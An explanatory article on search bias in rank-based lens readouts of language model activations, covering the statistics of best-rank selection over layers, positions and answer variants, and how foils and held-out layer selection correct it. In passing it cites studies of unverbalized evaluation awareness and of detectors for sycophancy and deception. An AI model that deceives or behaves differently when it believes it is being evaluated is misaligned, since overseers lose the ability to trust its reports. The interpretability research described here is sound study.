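# Search bias in rank-based readouts of language models: what taking the best rank over layers and answer variants does to the evidence

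## What is a rank-based readout, and where does the search come in?

A large language model computes many internal states before it produces the first word of an answer. A rank-based readout decodes one of these states into a list of words, ordered from best match to worst. Researchers use such readouts to find out whether a model has computed something that does not appear in its output, such as the middle step of a two-step question. They decide which word they expect, look up its rank in the list, and count a hit if it is near the top.

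A single question produces hundreds or thousands of internal states, and most words have several written forms. Search bias is the inflation that results when a researcher looks through all of them and keeps only the best rank the expected word reached. Some hits will come from chance alone, and a model or prompt that got a longer search will look better than one that got a shorter search.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

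Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The four newer models studied in *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) have vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144. A token often includes the space before it, so the model gives separate scores to " Spain" in the middle of a sentence and "Spain" at the start of a line.

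At every token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector and adds an update to it. Within a layer, an attention block moves information between positions and an MLP block processes information at each position, as described in the explainer *J-Space*. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

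In the largest version of GPT-2, each token's vector has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers, so a twenty-token prompt produces 960 layer outputs. A readout can use any of them.

### From an activation to a ranking

The logit lens is the simplest way to do it. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. It takes the vector h from an intermediate layer and treats it as if it had already come out of the last one:

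softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's own final normalisation. On GPT-2 the method sometimes gave nonsense in the very early layers, then guesses of roughly the right kind, then something close to the final prediction. It depends on all layers using much the same coordinates, and in some models they do not. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token.

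Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, added a correction. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is

softmax(W_U norm(J h))

with a separate matrix J for each layer. A Jacobian records how much each number in an output vector changes when one nudges each number in an input vector. In this case the input is the residual stream at the chosen layer, and the output is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position and all later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts. They had a reason for averaging: a Jacobian from one prompt would mix a general tendency to produce a word with whatever that prompt happened to do with it. Setting J to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens, as *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) notes.

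The correction helps most in the middle of the network. On one two-step question given to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the logit lens returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until well past the halfway point. In roughly the first third of the network, both lenses give mostly noise, but a noisy layer still produces a complete ranking, so some word always comes first.

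Belrose and colleagues proposed another variant, the tuned lens, which learns an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) for each layer to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on questions with an unspoken middle step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step.

To build a supervised probe, a researcher collects labeled activations, say from sentences in the past and present tenses, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The probe gives a score for that one property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces how such classifiers became a standard way to test whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length can be recovered from a layer. A lens needs no labels for the concept and ranks every token in the vocabulary at once. This is convenient,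 but it also lets a researcher look at the ranked list before deciding which words count. With a probe, the researcher must choose the concept before training, though they can still search over layers.

### Rank, hit@k and best rank

The rank of a token at one layer and position is one plus the number of tokens that score higher, so the top token has rank 1, as in *LLM Microscope* (2025). Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it does not affect ranks. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that, for the J-lens, each token has a fixed direction at each layer, and sorting the vocabulary by the inner product of those directions with h gives the same list. A token's rank depends on the scores of the whole vocabulary, so it can improve because the token's own score rose or because the scores of other tokens fell.

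The word a researcher expects to find is the target. Hit@k equals 1 if the target's rank is k or better, and 0 otherwise. One combination of layer, position, written form and candidate answer is an opportunity, and all the opportunities that a researcher examines for one item make up the search set. The best rank is the minimum over that set:

best rank = min { rank at o : o in the search set }

The best rank is 10 or better exactly when at least one opportunity gives a hit@10. So "in the top 10 at any layer" and "best rank over layers is at most 10" are the same statistic, even though the first sounds less selective.

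### One question, three verdicts

Ni and Zou use the question "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is?" The answer is Madrid. The intermediate step is Spain, the bridge entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The ranks below are invented. They are for three written forms of the bridge entity at six layers of a 32-layer model with a vocabulary of 150,000, all at the last token of the prompt. A rank in the top 100 counts as a hit.

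| Layer | " Spain" | "Spain" | " Spanish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48,210 | 91,300 | 30,455 |
| 12 | 12,900 | 35,720 | 6,080 |
| 16 | 2,350 | 9,140 | 410 |
| 20 | 640 | 3,300 | 7 |
| 24 | 85 | 1,020 | 160 |
| 28 | 230 | 2,760 | 1,900 |

Suppose the researcher chose " Spain" at layer 20 before looking at the ranks. The rank there is 640, so the item is a miss. If the plan was instead to average hit@100 for " Spain" over the four layers from 16 to 28, the item scores 0.25, because only layer 24 is a hit. If the researcher takes the minimum over all eighteen cells, the rank is 7, from " Spanish" at layer 20, and the item counts as a full hit even with a top-10 threshold. The model did the same thing in all three cases. Half of the eighteen ranks are worse than 2,500, but the minimum does not reflect this.

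How strongly rank 7 counts as evidence depends on the best ranks that foils reach in the same search, which the table doesn't show. A foil is a word of the same kind that the model has no reason to represent here, such as Norway. Its best rank would be taken over the same eighteen cells, using " Norway", "Norway" and " Norwegian". Rank 7 is strong evidence if foils rarely do better than rank 3,000, but weak evidence if one foil in five reaches 7 or better in any cell.

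Taking the minimum rank across layers is reasonable because nobody knows beforehand at what depth a given step will show up. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 and followed the ranks of the partial results. The number 21 reached rank 1 at around 71 percent of the network's depth, 42 about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 only in the final layers. A fixed layer that suits 21 is therefore too early for 49. Models differ too. Ni and Zou read layers 23 to 30 in Qwen3.5-4B and layers 17 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although both have 32 layers (the rules for choosing the two bands also differed). The problem with searching several layers arises when the researcher interprets the result.

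### What makes a search set grow

Besides layers, the choices that enlarge a search are token positions, variants of the target, candidate answers, the threshold k, the wording of the prompt, and the number of sampled generations.

Searching over both layers and positions multiplies the number of ranks to check. The interactive display that Gurnee and colleagues built makes this easy by showing the top token for every layer at every position, plus a heatmap of ranks for any word the user pins. That is fine for exploration. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the J-lens will be useful largely for generating hypotheses and will produce many false positives, through either errors of the method or misinterpretation. But wide searches are also used to compute scores. One of Gurnee and colleagues' own measures counts a concept as recovered if it reaches the top k at any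 layer, and Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, count every cell of the full layer-by-position grid in which any token of the concept makes the top 10.

Some papers use narrower designs. *Silent Alarm* (2026) takes all its internal measurements at the last token of the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages over layers 24 to 58, a range taken from earlier results by Gurnee and colleagues and therefore chosen without using the labels in the new data.

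Taking the best rank over variants of the answer is also a search. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applied a related decoding method to Gemma 3 4B on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", and some of the resulting lists include "bridge", "bridges" and "Bridge". Counting all three as the target is reasonable, but it gives the target three vocabulary entries, while most words in the list have one. Multi-word names raise the same issue. Ni and Zou take the best rank over the first tokens of an entity's content words, so their band average still includes a minimum over a few tokens, even though it doesn't select among layers. They apply the same rule to a control entity.

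Accepting more than one word as the answer adds chances of a hit. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tasks, the model had to count the characters in a 40-character line, and the J-lens list included "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". A researcher who accepted these near misses would have six targets instead of one.

The threshold k works differently. Raising it adds no cells but makes every cell easier to hit. Ni and Zou had declared k = 10, found that it selected no layers on development data for Qwen3.5-4B, and moved to k = 100 before any test run. Their measure is hit@k for the bridge minus hit@k for the control. In cases where Qwen3.5-4B had conformed to a wrong majority, the difference was 0.12 at k = 10, 0.85 at k = 100 and 0.70 at k = 500. Raising k cannot remove hits, so the control must have gained more hits than the bridge between k = 100 and k = 500.

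The scale used to report a rank is also a choice. *Gathered, Not Admitted* tracked one concept's visibility as a percentile, as the logarithm of the rank and as a margin over control words, and the peak shifted by about fifteen layers depending on the measure.

Rewording a prompt until the target turns up repeats the whole search with each new wording. Sampling ten answers and reading all ten also repeats the search, and each answer adds new positions to it. A readout at the last prompt token avoids the problem with sampling, because the model has not generated anything at that point.

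With modest numbers (40 layers, 20 positions, three variants, two candidate answers), one item already has 4,800 opportunities to rank high. These are far from independent, because each layer only adds an update to the vector it receives, so the effective number is smaller. In a single cell chosen beforehand, a word no likelier than any other to rank high would reach rank 7 or better in a vocabulary of 150,000 about one time in twenty thousand. It is natural to judge the best rank by that figure too, even though the target had thousands of opportunities to reach it. The search also distorts comparisons between conditions when one has longer prompts or more accepted spellings than the other.

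The same problem arises in other sciences. Particle physicists call it the look-elsewhere effect. A bump in the data is much more likely to appear by chance somewhere in a wide range of masses than at one mass chosen in advance. Neuroscientists call it circular analysis when someone picks the brain regions that respond most strongly in a data set and then uses the same data to measure how strongly they respond.

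## How far does the minimum improve a rank by chance?

If a word has a one in 20,000 chance of reaching rank 7 in any one cell, taking its best rank over 4,800 independent cells raises that chance to about one in five. This calculation assumes that the cells are independent and that every word is equally likely to hold every rank. Both assumptions are false for language models, but they are a useful starting point because dropping them one at a time shows how much of a chance hit rate comes from the search and how much comes from the choice of word.

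### Independent opportunities and uniform ranks

Call the size of the vocabulary V, and suppose the target is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to V. At one opportunity, k of the V ranks count as hits, so the probability of a hit is k/V and the probability of a miss is 1 − k/V. Now give the target M opportunities. Its best rank is worse than k only if all M of them miss. If they are independent, the probabilities of missing multiply, which gives

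P(best rank ≤ k) = 1 − (1 − k/V)^M

With the threshold of k = 100 that Ni and Zou use and the smallest of their vocabularies, 128,256 tokens, a single opportunity produces a chance hit 0.08 percent of the time. Four variants at each of 32 layers make 128 opportunities and a chance hit rate of 9.5 percent. Reading ten token positions as well brings it to 63 percent. (Ni and Zou did not search like this. They read one position and average over layers.)

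| Search | M | Chance of hit@10 | Chance of hit@100 | Median best rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one variant, one position | 1 | 0.008% | 0.08% | 64,128 |
| 32 layers | 32 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 2,749 |
| 32 layers, 4 variants | 128 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 32 layers, 4 variants, 10 positions | 1,280 | 9.5% | 63% | 70 |

The last column comes from setting the probability to one half and solving for the rank:

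median best rank ≈ V(1 − 2^(−1/M))

Half of all random words reach a rank of 693 or better, in the top 0.6 percent of the vocabulary, when they get 128 independent opportunities each. On a test of 200 items, the expected number of hits at k = 100 from unrelated words is about 19. With 1,280 opportunities, it is 126.

The figure 9.5 percent appears twice in the table because the chance of a hit is close to kM/V as long as kM/V is small. A threshold ten times stricter therefore offsets a search at most ten times longer. At k = 100, the chance hit rate passes 5 percent at only 66 opportunities and one half at 889. Two variants at each of 32 layers already make 64 opportunities.

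A larger vocabulary makes the same top-100 rule stricter. With 262,144 tokens, the probability that at least one of the 128 opportunities reaches the top 100 by chance is 4.8 percent instead of 9.5 percent.

The problem is more serious when a researcher compares two conditions. Suppose a short prompt offers one position to read and a long prompt offers ten. With 32 layers and four variants for both, random words score 9.5 percent on the short prompt and 63 percent on the long one, a gap of more than 50 percentage points even though the model has computed nothing about the target in either condition.

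### What happens when the opportunities are not independent

Without independence, the formula fails, but the answer still has limits. Write p_o for the probability of a chance hit at opportunity o. Then

largest p_o ≤ P(at least one hit) ≤ sum of all p_o

The lower limit holds because adding opportunities cannot remove a hit. The chance of a hit equals this limit when every item with a hit anywhere also has one at the best opportunity. The upper limit, known as Boole's inequality, holds because adding the separate probabilities counts an item once for each hit. The chance of a hit equals the upper limit when no item has more than one hit.

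For the 128 opportunities above, the limits are 0.08 percent and 10 percent. The independent figure of 9.5 percent is close to the upper limit because independent rare events seldom coincide. So when the chance hit rate is low, correlation between opportunities can reduce it a lot but can hardly raise it. With 1,280 opportunities, the limits are 0.08 percent and 99.8 percent and independence gives 63 percent, so correlation can move the rate further in either direction.

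Data in *Darkness Visible* (2026) show where a real search can fall between the limits of fully overlapping and independent readings, although for correct tokens rather than chance hits. The paper reports tuned-lens readings of a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens of text, taken at the embedding and after each layer. The last reading was the best, with the correct next token ranked first 39.0 percent of the time. The correct token never ranked first at any depth in 53.0 percent of cases, so it ranked first in at least one of the thirteen readings in 47.0 percent, only eight percentage points more than in the last reading alone. If the readings had been independent, with the same thirteen success rates, about 95 percent of the tokens would have had a hit.

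This is close to the lower limit, but the same may not be true for foils. Once a model has identified the right word, later layers are likely to keep it at the top. Nothing similar keeps a foil in the top 100 if it gets there by chance, so it may drop out at the next layer while another foil takes its place.

### Why neighbouring layers agree

Under the logit lens, a token's score is the inner product of its unembedding vector with the residual stream, apart from normalisation. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so the score at the next layer is the old score plus the update's contribution. If the update is small compared with the residual stream, most tokens keep roughly the same rank.

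Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school-level maths problems. The relative size was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The logit lens's top five tokens also began to overlap with the model's final top five at about the middle. A search over the second half of the layers therefore probably reads much the same list many times.

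*Write Back the Δ* (2026) compared the residual stream at different depths on 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each. Adjacent states were highly similar, but the changes accumulated as the distance between layers grew. Taking the best rank over layers 20 and 21 may therefore give little more than one chance at a low rank, while taking it over layers 8 and 28 could give close to two.

The J-lens complicates this somewhat because it uses a different matrix at each layer, so nearly identical activations at two layers can produce different rankings. One would expect rankings to agree less between token positions than between adjacent layers, because each position starts from its own token. However, positions in one prompt share a topic, which can bring up the same words at all of them.

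### The effective number of opportunities

It would be convenient to replace M in the formula with a smaller number that accounts for the overlap. Geneticists had this problem earlier. They test hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for association with a trait, and many of the markers are correlated. Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on...*, give the definition that carries over here. If every opportunity has the same chance hit rate p, and the whole search has chance hit rate P_any, then

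M_eff = log(1 − P_any) / log(1 − p)

The effective number of opportunities, M_eff, is the number of independent opportunities that would give the same probability, P_any, of at least one chance hit. It solves P_any = 1 − (1 − p)^M_eff, where p is the probability of a chance hit at a single opportunity. If each of 32 layers gives a chance hit 0.08 percent of the time and a search over all of them gives at least one 0.7 percent of the time, M_eff is about 9.

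When the single-opportunity rates differ, the effective number of independent looks depends on which rate goes into the denominator. For the correct words in *Darkness Visible*, the thirteen readings are equivalent to about 1.3 independent looks at the best layer, or 2.9 at a layer with the average success rate. Anyone who reports an effective number should say which rate they used.

Effective numbers can also be added across independent blocks, but Halle and colleagues show that this works only if every block uses the same single-test rate. If ten token positions were independent and each was worth 9 opportunities, the search would be worth 90, because the probabilities of finding nothing multiply and their logarithms add. For a lens, the chance hit rate p must be the same at every position. Using the same k everywhere is not enough if foils rank higher at some positions than at others.

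Calculating M_eff from the formula requires P_any, the quantity the researcher wanted in the first place. Estimating M_eff from something easier, such as the correlations between layers, may be unreliable. Halle and colleagues reviewed five methods of this kind, all of which compute an effective number from the correlations between markers without accounting for the statistical test. In general, the methods did not hold the false positive rate at the level they were meant to guarantee.

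A similar shortcut exists for language models. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define an effective depth for a network of L layers:

D_eff = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − j/L) ρ(j))

Here ρ(j) is the average similarity between layers that are j apart, and the sum runs from j = 1 to L − 1. D_eff would be L if the layers had nothing in common and 1 if they were all the same. Gahtan and colleagues measured values from 1.15 to 2.30 in models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers. If D_eff were the number of opportunities for a rank to improve by chance, a search over 64 layers would offer only about two, and search bias would be a minor concern.

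But D_eff is not that number. Because each state contains all the earlier updates, D_eff stays below 2 even in an idealised network where every update is completely unlike the others. Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading a low value as a sign that the model wastes its depth. Their similarity measure also ignores rotations, so it would treat two layers as identical if one layer's activations were a rotated copy of the other's. A lens reading both layers through the same unembedding matrix could still return completely different words. Search bias depends on whether the top of the lens's word list changes from layer to layer, which a researcher can check directly.

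### Counting the words in the lists

Take one item and let T_o be the set of k tokens at the top of the list at opportunity o. A target has a hit somewhere in the search exactly when it belongs to at least one of these sets. For a target that the researcher picks at random from the whole vocabulary, without looking at the lists, this gives

P(hit at any opportunity) = (number of distinct tokens in T_1 ∪ T_2 ∪ … ∪ T_M) / V

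This is exact for each item, whatever the correlation between layers. Averaging over items gives the rate for a data set. The earlier limits also follow from it, since the union contains at least k tokens (if all the lists are the same) and at most kM (if no token appears twice).

Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of only 20 tokens, three layers and k = 3:

| Layer | Top three tokens |
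|---|---|
| 10 | the, country, Spain |
| 20 | country, Spain, France |
| 30 | Spain, France, Italy |

The three lists have nine places but only five distinct tokens, so a random target appears in at least one list 5/20 = 25 percent of the time. The chance is 15 percent for a single layer and would be 39 percent for three independent layers. The effective number of independent layers is therefore log(0.75)/log(0.85), or about 1.8.

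For realistic sizes and low hit rates, the effective number of opportunities is close to the number of distinct tokens in the layers' top-k lists divided by k. If the top-100 lists of 32 layers contain 900 distinct tokens between them, the search amounts to about 9 opportunities. The top-10 lists of the same layers might contain 150 distinct tokens, which raises the number to 15. Halle and colleagues note that the effective number depends on the threshold. With a lens, this happens because the order at the very top may change more or less from layer to layer than the membership of the top 100 does. Researchers should not reuse an effective number calculated at one k for another.

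The same count works for foils. The chance hit rate is the number of foils that appear in the union of the lists, divided by the number in the pool. A foil with several variants counts once if any of them appears, as a target would. If the pool in the example is France, Italy, Norway, Peru and Japan, the union contains France and Italy, so the chance hit rate is 40 percent rather than the 25 percent given by the uniform formula. The search over layers did not cause this difference, because the list at layer 30 alone contains both countries.

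Counting takes little work, since the lists come from activations the researcher has already decoded. It takes more work in other fields. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) uses the same definition of the effective number of tests for patterns in graphs, and estimates the single-test threshold by shuffling the class labels 1,000 times and repeating the analysis each time.

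### Common and topical words

The top 100 of any list has 100 places, so the average hit@100 over a vocabulary of V tokens, at one opportunity, is always 100/V, whatever the lens or layer. The uniform assumption is therefore right about the average token. It goes wrong for the tokens researchers pick, which are words for countries, cities, colours, numbers and languages, tested in prompts where such words are expected.

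Some tokens rank high in many different contexts. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, gave five models 50,000 short contexts from each of three collections of text and counted how often each token was among the ten most likely continuations. If every token were equally likely to make the top ten, a token in a vocabulary of 128,256 would do so in about four of the 50,000 contexts. Every model had at least one token that made the top ten in more than 10,000. The tokens that did so most often were newlines, commas and words such as "the" and "and".

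These counts come from the models' final predictions. In early layers, the effect of frequency can be even stronger. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to Wikipedia passages. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first more than 75 percent of the time at the first layer, compared with 33 percent at the output. If ranks were uniform, ten tokens out of about 50,000 would rank first 0.02 percent of the time. Gupta and colleagues explain this as guessing, because a layer that still has little information about the context does best by proposing words that are common anywhere.

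A rarer word is less likely to produce a chance hit than the uniform formula predicts. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent make up nearly all of the vocabulary, but they held first place for only about 10 percent of passages in the early layers. The average rare token therefore came first there about a tenth as often as the formula predicts. If chance hits depended on overall frequency alone, the formula would overstate the chance of a false hit for a word like "Norway".

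Topic is the bigger problem for such words. Nielsen and colleagues found that the favoured tokens change with the kind of text. For Pythia on one collection, the number of times a token appeared in the top ten had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in that collection, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books. They compared whole collections rather than single prompts, but a prompt about countries plausibly has the same effect on a smaller scale, improving the ranks of country names in general.

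Something similar happens within single prompts on multiple-choice questions. Gupta and colleagues followed the average ranks of the answer letters A, B, C and D through the layers. All the valid options rose to the top of the list in roughly the first half of the network, and the model chose between them only later. A researcher who finds the correct letter in the top four at a middle layer has learned very little, because the three wrong letters are probably there too.

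A word also ranks better when it appears in the prompt. *Gathered, Not Admitted* studies whether a language model represents the language of a passage. Some of its prompts need a table of language names, so the study puts the same table in every prompt. In a test that left the table out of the prompts that didn't need it, the expected word appeared in only one condition's prompts, and the main effect grew by 26 percent.

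The lens itself may add to the unevenness. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that the logit lens favours some tokens over others. A word the lens favours will look as if the model had computed it on many items.

### Separating the search from the word

Actual chance hit rates can therefore be far above k/V even before any search. In Ni and Zou's development data for Qwen3.5-4B, for example, the control entity reached the top 100 2 to 5 percent of the time, although k/V is under 0.1 percent.

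Suppose a foil has a 3 percent chance of a hit at each of eight layers, and a researcher counts a hit at any of them. By the earlier limits, the chance hit rate is between 3 and 24 percent. If the layers are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.97^8, or about 22 percent.

With V = 128,256 and k = 100, two effects raise the chance rate from the uniform 0.08 percent to 22 percent. The word's frequency and topic raise it to 3 percent at a single opportunity, a factor of about 38, and the search then raises it to 22 percent, a factor of about 7. Each effect needs its own correction. A researcher who corrects for the search but keeps the uniform assumption would expect chance hits on 0.6 percent of items, about 35 times too few. One who picks a good foil but reads it at only one layer would expect 3 percent, too low by a factor of 7. *Gathered, Not Admitted* avoids the search by averaging each concept's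 percentile over layers 24 to 59 instead of taking the best, and one of its measures compares the concept with control words of similar frequency.

The size of the second step depends on how the hits are spread over items. In every row of the next table, a foil has a hit 3 percent of the time at each of the eight layers, so the rows would look the same to a researcher who examined the layers separately.

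| How the foil's hits are spread | Hit at any of 8 layers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| On 3% of items it hits at all eight layers, on the rest at none | 3.0% | 1.0 |
| On 6% of items it has a 50% chance at each layer, on the rest none | 6.0% | 2.0 |
| On 15% of items it has a 20% chance at each layer, on the rest none | 12.5% | 4.4 |
| On every item it has a 3% chance at each layer | 21.6% | 8.0 |
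| On 24% of items it hits at exactly one layer, on the rest at none | 24.0% | 9.0 |

The second and third rows seem the most realistic. In both, the layers are independent for any given item, and they are correlated overall only because some items favour the foil and others don't. A country that shares a continent or a language with the right answer will do well on a few questions and badly on the others. So even if neighbouring layers did not resemble each other, differences between items would keep the effective number below eight. The last row is unlikely, but it shows that the effective number can exceed the real one when a hit at one layer rules out hits at the rest.

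A search raises the chance hit rate of very common words by a smaller factor than that of rare ones. A token that is already in the top 100 on 90 percent of items at one layer can gain at most ten percentage points from all the other layers. Nearly all of its chance hits come from its frequency, and a researcher would notice the problem without any search. A rare name that hits 0.1 percent of the time at one layer can reach almost 13 percent over 128 opportunities, and a check at one layer would not reveal the problem.

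## Is choosing one best layer for all items as harmful as choosing one for each item?

Per-item selection keeps the best result from each item's opportunities, which can raise a rare name's chance of a hit from 0.1 percent to 13 percent. In dataset-level selection, a researcher instead scores each layer on the whole set of items and uses the layer with the highest average for all of them. This also keeps the best of many results, but it usually does much less harm. Its bias shrinks as the researcher adds items, while the bias from per-item selection stays the same.

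### How lucky is the winning layer?

Suppose a model has 32 layers and the true hit rate at every one of them is exactly 50 percent. On a finite set of items, some layers will score above 50 percent by luck and others below. The winner is one of the lucky ones, so its score is too high. The expected excess is the optimism of the selection. For m layers with independent errors, n items and a true rate p, it is roughly

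optimism ≈ c(m) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error of one layer's score. The factor c(m) is the expected maximum of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.42 for 8 layers, 2.07 for 32 and 2.34 for 64. With 32 layers and 500 items, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and the optimism is 4.6 points. With 50 items, the optimism rises to 14.6 points. Halving the optimism takes four times as many items, while doubling the number of layers from 32 to 64 raises it by 13 percent.

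Per-item selection is what happens when the group of items sharing a layer shrinks to one:

| Items sharing one choice of layer | Expected score of the best of 32 layers | Optimism |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 51.5% | 1.5 points |
| 500 | 54.6% | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 64.6% | 14.6 points |
| 5 | 92.7% | 42.7 points |
| 1 | almost 100% | 50 points |

Adding items reduces the inflation of chance hits when one layer is chosen for all items, because the choice then depends on more items, but not when a layer is chosen for each item, because each choice still depends on one item. The foil from the previous section has a 3 percent chance of a hit at each of eight independent layers. Its best single layer would score about 6.7 percent on 50 items, 4.1 percent on 500 and 3.3 percent on 5,000. With per-item selection, its expected hit rate is 21.6 percent at all three sizes. A larger test set only measures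 that rate more precisely, with a standard error of 5.8 percentage points at 50 items and 0.6 at 5,000.

Many studies choose layers at a level in between, such as one for each language or type of prompt. If 32 layers are equally good and each condition uses whichever one scores highest on its own items, a condition with 50 items will look 10 points better on average than one with 500. Choosing a layer for each condition doesn't always make much difference, though. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured how much probes for medical questions got worse as the wording moved away from textbook style. The average loss was 0.095 with a separate layer for each model and style, and 0.080 with one layer per model.

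The thirteen readings in *Darkness Visible* let us compare both kinds of selection on the same data. Choosing the best reading for each token, instead of one for all tokens, added eight percentage points. With so many tokens, luck in choosing the single reading should add only a fraction of a point, but the eight-point gain would remain even with ten times as much text. Some of that gain may be real, since a model can rank the right word first and then move it down, but foils are needed to measure how much.

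The formula overstates the optimism for most real models because it assumes that errors at different layers are independent. Every layer is scored on the same items, and a hard item tends to lower all the scores together. If the errors at any two layers have a correlation of 0.9, the optimism falls to √(1 − 0.9), or about a third, of its value under independence, and the 4.6 points become 1.5. The optimism also falls when one layer is clearly better than the rest, since chance then rarely changes which layer is chosen.

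### Measured sizes

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, from 16 open models. Each of their eleven tasks had about 800 examples, which they split into three folds so that no word appeared in both training and test data. They fitted a probe at each of twelve evenly spaced layers and, for each test fold, used the layer with the best mean accuracy on the other two folds. The peak accuracy over layers was higher than the held-out accuracy at the layers chosen this way by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. These gaps are somewhat smaller, as expected, than the 0.029 the formula gives for twelve independent layers and 800 examples at 50 percent accuracy. They are averages over models, and single models may have larger gaps.

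In preliminary runs, Acharya and colleagues took the maximum over every fourth layer, so deeper models had more layers to choose from. At that spacing, the maximum is over about four layers in a 16-layer model and about ten in a 40-layer model, which raises c(m) from 1.03 to 1.54. This is a problem for a study whose main finding is that a signal grows with model size, because larger models tend to be deeper. Acharya and colleagues had decided in advance to restate the preliminary results if the optimism exceeded 0.03 and rose with depth at a correlation above 0.5. Neither happened, but they measured the optimism with the new design, in which every model has twelve layers to choose from, so the correlation is weak evidence about the old design. More reassuringly, switching from the old method to the new one changed the accuracy on each task by at most 0.021.

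The gap can be much larger. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed the layers of models trained on recordings of brain activity. They mostly measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Their selection penalty is

penalty = best test score at any layer − test score at the layer that did best on validation data

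Across 36 combinations of model and benchmark, the penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In nine of them, the intermediate layer that Jeon and colleagues chose on test data seemed to beat the output layer, but the one they chose on validation data trailed the output layer by more than 0.01. In one case, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

The penalty includes both luck and any failure of the validation data to find a good layer. On one benchmark, Jeon and colleagues validated on two people and tested on two others, and the best layer may really differ between the two pairs. The gap that Acharya and colleagues measured has the same two parts.

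Even a small selection bias matters if the effect being measured is smaller. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, as a detector of problems such as sycophancy and deception. For each benchmark they had 15 to 40 strategies for turning Jev's answers into a score. They picked the best specifically worded strategy on one half of the items and scored it on the other, averaging over 20 random splits that kept items from the same source together. Specific wording beat a generic question by a median of 0.006 in AUROC, with a confidence interval that included zero. Choosing and scoring the strategy on the same items would have added 0.008, more than the gain itself. These figures come from benchmarks with 31 to 300 items.

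The same caution applies to plots of accuracy by layer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) examines activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles were trained on activations from only three depths, and on four target models the best layer overall beat the best of those three by 3 to 5 points. Each layer's score came from 100 samples, so its standard error was nearly 5 points. Picking the best from a larger set of layers could by itself produce gaps of this size.

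### Choosing the layer on other items

A researcher can remove the optimism by choosing the layer on one set of items and scoring it on another. To avoid wasting data, they can rotate the sets:

1. Divide the items into, say, five folds and set one aside.
2. Score every candidate layer on the other four folds and pick the best.
3. Score that layer once on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat until each fold has had its turn, and average the five scores.

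A probe needs a second round of cross-validation inside step 2, a procedure called nested selection, because a probe scores too well on items it was trained on. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used nested selection to test whether a 4-billion-parameter model's activations predict, before it writes any code, whether the code will pass its tests. He split 444 programming tasks into training and test sets 50 times. Within each training set, he used five-fold cross-validation to choose one of eight layers and a setting that limits overfitting. He then refitted the probe on the whole training set and scored it once on the test set. The mean AUROC was 0.881.

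Layer 30 won 16 of the 50 splits, layer 29 won 13, and every other layer won at least two. All eight layers performed almost equally well, so this variation does not undermine the score. But it means that 0.881 describes the whole procedure rather than layer 30, and the result gives little reason to locate the information in one particular layer.

Acharya and colleagues point out that their selection was not fully nested, because the accuracies they used to choose a layer for one fold came from probes trained partly on that fold. This problem doesn't arise for a logit lens or a J-lens whose matrices were already fitted on other text. Neither is fitted to the test items, so steps 1 to 4 are enough.

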